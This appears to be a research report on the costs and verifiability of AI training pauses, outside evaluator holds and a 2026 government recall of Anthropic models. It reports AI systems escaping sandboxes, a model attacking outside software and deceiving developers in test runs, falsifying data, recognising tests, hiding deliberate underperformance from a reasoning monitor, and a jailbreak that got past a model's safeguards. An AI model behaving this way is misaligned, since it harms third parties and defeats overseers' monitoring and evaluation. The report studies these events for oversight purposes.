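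Anthropic was also keeping some newer models from general release until it had better misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the paused launches and a 14-day waiting period among the voluntary measures that Amodei described. Anthropic still released other models that autumn: Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Any income lost to the pretraining delay would therefore fall mostly in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

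Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. But if its computing power kept growing at the 2026 rate, a training run that started 42 days late might finish only 27 days late, which would use up less than a third of the lead.

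A company also loses less from a pause if its rivals slow down. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, argued that OpenAI had been slowed by about the same amount that autumn. OpenAI halted RL training twice, for a total of 25 days, though RL training is different work from a pretraining run.

In early December the pause was continuing. Amodei had said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short by January. He did not make the restart depend on an outside body's approval.

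### The delay in the prospectus and in the essay

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the US public. The company listed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" among its risk factors. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that training pauses could delay revenue.

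Amodei's essay presents the same decision as proof that Anthropic is willing to slow down. It treats the length of the delay, which the prospectus lists as a danger to the business, as a measure of how seriously the company takes safety. The two accounts are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month, but Anthropic and Amodei each had a reason to stress the cost. A company lists every loss it can foresee in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later complain that it hid one. In the essay, a larger sacrifice strengthened the case for the laws Amodei was proposing. Neither purpose required an estimate of the likely loss.

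A warning in a list this long is weak evidence of how probable the company thought the loss was. Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

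Anthropic also warned investors that if its models developed faster than its safeguards, it could face more safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. It did not tell them whether it considered this a larger risk to the business than moving too slowly.

NDTV's account of the prospectus gives only one reason for the delay, protecting model weights and other intellectual property from theft, while the essay adds alignment. Protecting the weights would make business sense even for a company that cared nothing about safety, because a thief could use a model that Anthropic had spent billions of dollars developing. Part of the delay's cost is therefore ordinary spending to protect an asset.

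thezvi read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. The pretraining delay is a partial exception, because Anthropic did not wait for its competitors. It was, however, a single decision about one model. The company did not promise investors that it would delay the next one as well.

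### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day the essay was published. They closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches concluded that the market had not treated the six-week delay as a cost.

The timing makes that conclusion unreliable. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that track an index must hold the shares in it, whatever they think of the company. These funds tend to buy near the close, and other traders buy earlier in the hope of selling to them. Those traders could have caused part of the rise at the open, even though it came soon after the essay. The price could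 therefore have risen even if investors as a whole disliked the delay.

Index buying can be large for a newly listed company because few of its shares trade freely. JPMorgan expected funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares when the company joined another index, the Nasdaq 100, in December, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Anthropic had sold $81.3 billion of shares in its public offering. Joining an index does not guarantee a rise, though. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Subtracting a standard index effect from the change in Anthropic's share price therefore would not isolate the essay's effect.

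The shares were also moving sharply for other reasons. Anthropic sold them at $83. They began trading at $111.50 on 19 November, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, and had recovered to $91.88, 24% above that low, by the last close before the essay. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Traders may have acted on the rumours, although Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

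The delay's effect on the share price would be hard to detect even on a quiet trading day. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a rise of $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion. Leaving every research chip idle for six weeks would waste about $3 billion, just over 1% of that gain. Much of the news was also already public, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay before its shares began trading on the exchange.

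### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the change, and it alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned all along to spend the following weeks on later stages of their training. It could then present an ordinary gap between runs as a sacrifice.

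The prospectus is the best evidence that something really changed, because under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in a registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches accepts this point and believes that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic also disclosed the delay in October, before the month the run was due to start, so Amodei did not invent it for an essay at the end of November.

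Legal liability adds credibility only to what Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, which reportedly says that the company decided on a delay of at least a month and gives a reason. The move from November to January comes from the essay. The law also protects less against this kind of falsehood than against most others, because it mainly compensates investors who lose money when bad news comes out. If Anthropic had exaggerated the delay, investors would learn that its next model was closer than they had thought, which might not lower the share price. A scandal about dishonesty could lower it, but investors would have to show a loss. A company could also truthfully report a delay that barely set it back, because it was not quite ready to start the run.

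Employees are another safeguard against a false pause. Jacob Young, also commenting on the post, expected someone to expose Anthropic if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. More than 100 people were changing jobs inside the company, and many others must know when a run on that scale begins, so a completely false pause is unlikely. Employees are less able to show whether the run would have started in November anyway, because managers could honestly disagree about when it would have been ready.

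Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account of its September pause. Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw that OpenAI reported to them and released corrected versions of the software. The record supports OpenAI's claim that it searched for weaknesses, but does not prove that every training run stopped for 11 days.

The most direct check would be to show an outsider the training schedule and records of how the chips were used. METR had researchers inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that includes the date of the prospectus, to study how fast the company's AI was improving. An evaluator with similar access could record a planned start date in advance, confirm later that the run had not begun, and check whether the chips had gone to other work that advanced the same model. Without such a check, the evidence that Anthropic's delay happened is much stronger than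 the evidence for Amodei's account of its cost.

The table lists the pauses in roughly the order they began. The dollar amounts are estimates from this section. Those for idle chips are upper limits and exclude lost revenue.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length and end | Cost disclosed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | Model considered too dangerous for the public | General release | Use of Opus models | February to June | Part of a several-month lead; about $710 million if revenue would have risen 10% |
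| Anthropic: summer pause | Models reached real systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments and some cybersecurity evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | About 150 engineers reassigned, starting in April |
| OpenAI: August pause | Sandbox escape and Astra's hacking ability | RL training of the latest models for deployment | Smaller runs, evaluations and products | Two weeks | Under $960 million in idle chips |
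| OpenAI: largest RL run | Same as above | Start of the run | Same as above | A few weeks, until new security requirements were in place on 28 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI: September pause | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Customer products | 11 days, until repairs were complete on 1 October | Under $750 million in idle chips |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Use of GPT-6 Astra | From 28 September; possibly replaced by a later version | Unknown |
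| Anthropic: next model | Higher standard for security and alignment | Start of pretraining | Smaller research and existing products | At least six weeks, from November to January | More than 100 staff being moved; possible loss of revenue and lead |
| Anthropic: some newer models | Misuse classifiers needed improvement | General release | Existing products | Still in force on 30 November | Unknown |

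## Waiting for independent evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to end their pauses in 2026. In a hold, a developer instead waits for an outside evaluator to finish examining a model. The cost depends mainly on how long the examination takes and how much of it the evaluator can do before the model is ready for sale.

### The steps of an outside evaluation

The company and the evaluator first agree which versions of the model the evaluator may test, for how long, and what it may publish. They often rush this before a release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Agreements for evaluators to work inside a company take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access on 12 September 2026. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days later, and OpenAI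 announced its first agreements after 65 days. Disputes over trade secrets lengthen the talks, because the information a company most wants to protect may also be relevant to a model's risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The evaluator then either reuses existing tests, which saves time, or builds new ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit tested Astra's predecessor with four sets of difficult biology questions, three sets of multi-step computer tasks, such as designing proteins, and open-ended questioning by its own scientists.

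When a new kind of incident occurs, evaluators have to build a new test for it. After AI models had attacked real open-source software projects, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulation to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same. Other AI models generated every tool's responses, so Astra could not damage anything real. Astra sometimes correctly noticed flaws in the simulation, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Evaluators need more time to make a simulation harder to recognise.

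Evaluators need to run each test many times because the behaviour they are looking for may be rare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through one scenario 10,000 times, plus 20,000 control runs, and found that it falsified data in 17 of the 10,000. Apollo had three days for all its tests, and for only two of those days it had high-speed access to a version of Astra whose reasoning it could read. Poor access slows testing or leaves gaps in the results. In AISI's long hacking tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

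Evaluators then have to read what the model did. After the Hugging Face intrusion, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Astra's reasoning is even harder to read. AISI found that the model writes in a compressed style with more unclear phrases.

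The company usually reviews the findings before the public sees them. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. An evaluator can sometimes finish this process by the day the model is released. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the evaluations of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) to the days those models were released, but it dates the evaluation of Claude 3.7 to 4 April 2025, more than five weeks after Anthropic released the model.

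Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, repair it or wait. It may still be correcting the evidence when it decides. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the Astra card's account of what its alignment tests could not establish.

The table gives some of the durations that evaluators, companies and news outlets have reported.

| Evaluation | Time | What it covered |
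|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: Astra | 3 days | Deception and sabotage in six test environments |
| SecureBio: Astra | 4 business days | Biology, with a reduced scope |
| METR and Redwood Research: Hugging Face intrusion | 6 days on site | Records of the agents' actions |
| METR: risk report on several companies | February to March 2026 | Internal models, how the companies used and monitored them, and the pace of progress |
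| METR: inside Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | How fast the company's AI was improving |
| Apollo Research: inside OpenAI | 4 months, announced in November 2026 | Whether models try to undermine human control |

SecureBio had four days, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. NPR reported that AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

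### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff directly. Embedding evaluators could also shorten a hold, because they would already know the model's history when training ended.

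Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. METR received fuller access. Six of its employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

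Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less access than METR. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only the top tier, which includes METR, gets employee-like access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

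OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the six will examine training, evaluations and internal use. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Researchers from Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

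Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

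OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion is fair on the published terms. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the access that OpenAI agrees to. Even so, Apollo should learn far more from four months of work with training records than it did from its three days with Astra.

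No evaluator has announced a right to delay a training run or a release at OpenAI or Anthropic. Their new rights cover what they may see and publish. OpenAI requires Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them widely, but it runs that evaluation itself. Anthropic also keeps responsibility for the safety of its models. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious fault can therefore warn the company, and later the public, but the company decides whether to stop the training run or release.

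### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees more cautious. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

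Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned the company's remaining staff that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI signed those contracts five weeks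 later, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say it never told them the details. The effect on evaluations depends only partly on who is right. In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outside groups. If employees cannot tell which conversations are safe, evaluators will learn less from them or will have to wait for approval at each step.

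### What evaluators could not establish about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability in its safety rules, so it was a natural candidate for a hold.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Astra reasoned for longest, it remarked on being tested in 50.6% of samples, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

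AISI found worse behaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this explained the attacks. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results.

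AISI also ran out of time to test how well overseers can monitor Astra during long tasks with tools. Overseers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In simpler tests, Astra followed instructions about what to put in that reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, up from under 4 minutes. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it would succeed.

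SecureBio had meanwhile cut its biology assessment to fit four days, and METR's list of evaluations has no entry for Astra.

Apollo's statement largely supports Rodriguez's account that testers could not tell whether Astra was safe. However, neither Apollo nor AISI recommended against release in its statement, and AISI's statement is more about unfinished work than about the model as a whole.

OpenAI based its decision on a comparison in which it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company would monitor Astra's use of tools after release. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that the company probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming on tests.

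The comparison supports the claim that Astra breaks rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is weaker evidence that Astra is safer overall. A model that misbehaves half as often can still do more damage if it is much better at hacking. A longer hold could have given AISI time to finish its monitoring tests and follow-up experiments. Running the same tests for longer would not have solved the problem Apollo described, because Astra would still have recognised many of them as tests.

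### A hypothetical 30-day hold

Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue, about 15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the developer finishes the model and then waits 30 days for an evaluator, it can keep its chips in use, but it defers 30/365 of the $10 billion, or about $820 million. At Anthropic's margin of about 66%, that is $540 million, the late-release part of the direct-cost formula.

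The share of the $820 million that the developer loses permanently depends on when it releases its next model. If the next model comes out on its original date, the held model has 30 fewer days on sale and the developer loses the full $820 million. If every later release also slips by 30 days, the developer receives much the same income a month late. Assuming a 10% annual cost of capital, waiting an extra 30 days for $10 billion costs about $82 million.

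The developer can shorten the wait by letting evaluators start before training ends. If they work for 20 days on late checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model) and 10 days on the final model, the hold defers only $270 million. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment. But this testing can start too early to be useful. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning increased during RL training, so an evaluator who tested only an early version would have underestimated that ability.

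Staged access is another way to reduce the cost. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations, and SecureBio then tested the model's biological safeguards. If such customers account for 40% of expected revenue and can start at once, a 30-day hold for everyone else defers $490 million. Staged access works best when the main danger is misuse by the public. It protects less against the model itself acting without authorisation, because the model could do that on a trusted customer's computers too.

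| Arrangement | Length of hold after training | Share of sales held back | Revenue deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testing after training | 30 days | 100% | $820 million |
| Staged access | 30 days | 60% | $490 million |
| Early testing | 10 days | 100% | $270 million |
| Early testing and staged access | 10 days | 60% | $160 million |

Developers spend some time on final tests and repairs even without a hold, so only the days beyond that are an extra cost. SecureBio's assessment of Astra took six calendar days. Extending it to AEF-1's 20 business days, or four weeks, would have added 22 days. For the $10 billion model, that would defer about $600 million.

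These figures are for a hold on release, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. A hold on internal use could cover that kind of risk, but it would slow research, and that loss is harder to price than lost sales. METR avoids part of this problem in its risk reports by examining a company's internal models at regular intervals, whether or not a release is near.

### Who pays the evaluators, and how many there are

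Evaluators cost far less than the delay. At an assumed $1 million a year each, six evaluators cost about $500,000 for 30 days, while each day of the hypothetical hold defers $27 million in revenue. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, which is less than three days of that deferred revenue. A developer facing a mandatory hold would gain by paying for many more evaluators if they could finish even slightly sooner.

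But an evaluator paid by the developer may hesitate to publish bad news. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Another part of Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and said the money should come from a shared pool or from governments in the long term.

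METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donors. It still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and for free computing, which it has said gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people on its projects have close personal relationships with them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the industry during their careers. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would therefore reduce the already small number of qualified evaluators.

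CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, so its six people at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of its workforce. Placing six people at each of five companies would take 30. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that even six "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. His firm sells security services, but METR's experience at OpenAI, where three people had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, supports his point about the volume of documents.

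Giving more evaluators deep access also gives attackers more places to steal secrets from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Government evaluators avoid some of the conflicts but have little money. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, puts funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, at $10 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

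Some states are instead setting up systems to license or register evaluators. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such bills, according to CNBC. One establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, private groups that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards independent verification. In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would provide for similar organisations nationally. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the bill. He argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start approving whatever they are shown. Registration can address auditors' qualifications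 and conflicts of interest, but it does not by itself require a developer to wait for an auditor's results.

### Whether unreliable tests are worth waiting for

Waiting for a test is pointless if nobody can trust the result. Rodriguez likes the idea of holding a model until tests show it is safe, but thinks current tests are not good enough for that. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from testing single models to testing systems of many agents.

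Some of OpenAI's own experiments support this objection. When researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator could therefore spend 30 days measuring a model's abilities and still get the wrong answer, although Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would do this unprompted.

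Conrad Stosz of Transluce accepts that evaluators often cannot say whether their tests are sufficient, but considers the results among the best evidence the industry has. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks that tests have already provided important and fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

A test can also find faults even when a pass proves little. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A developer can act on this result before a wide release. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to interpret, as AISI's uncertainty about the simulated attacks shows, but the developer still learns where to investigate.

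Embedded evaluators can rely less on staged tests. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether models attempted it during real internal work. A model has less reason to treat ordinary work as a test, although OpenAI still found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the tasks it replayed with Astra. Reviewing records of training and internal work during training would also leave evaluators less to do in a hold at the end.

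How good the tests have to be depends on the size of the danger. A hold is worth its cost when

p × d × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model has a serious hidden fault, d is the probability that the extra testing finds it in time to prevent the harm, H is the cost of the harm, and C is the cost of the hold. Suppose p is 5%, H is $100 billion and C is the $540 million in lost margin from the 30-day example. The hold is then worthwhile if the tests have more than an 11% chance of finding the fault in time. With early testing and staged access, C falls to about $110 million and the required chance falls to about 2%. But if p is only 0.5%, the full 30-day hold would not be worthwhile even with perfect tests. People who agree about how unreliable the tests are can still disagree about the hold if they have different estimates of how likely and how costly a failure would be.

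The formula leaves out false reassurance. If a developer removes other safeguards because a model has passed, a poor test can leave the public worse off than no test would. A developer can limit this risk by treating a pass as weak evidence and keeping its monitoring in place after release.

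## Government holds on finished models

Outside evaluators can warn the public about a model but cannot stop its release. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department took two models offline for 18 days, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. This is the clearest case so far of the federal government stopping a finished model. The order did not affect Anthropic's training or its older models, so its costs came almost entirely from lost access to the two new ones.

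### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order.

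Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

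Rozenshtein notes that under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States, counts as exporting it to that person's country. The licence requirement therefore covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic cut everyone off because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to verify some business customers and keep serving them.

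### The reported jailbreak

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed minor flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

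Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models.

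The government may still have had reason to worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and researchers had found a gap in them within days. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model. The two sides disagreed partly about the facts and partly about whether to judge a model by the harm a known jailbreak allows or by the harm a worse one might allow.

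Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both its original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, and the government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

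### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce based the order on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person.

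Customers use Fable 5 over the internet, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a possible defence based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability this way, access to the answers might amount to access to the technology. The essay argues that this defence would probably fail. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

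Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. It dropped the case once it could use the models again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether the letter is lawful, and will probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

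### The easing and the lifting

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first because the government could approve its few users individually.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, help from its technical staff and significant computing power.

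By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passed these to its older Opus 4.8 model. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

### What 18 days offline cost

Anthropic has not published its lost sales, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. thezvi puts its growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 at 45%, which implies revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the two models would have raised revenue by 10%, their 18-day absence cost about $230 million in revenue and $150 million in margin.

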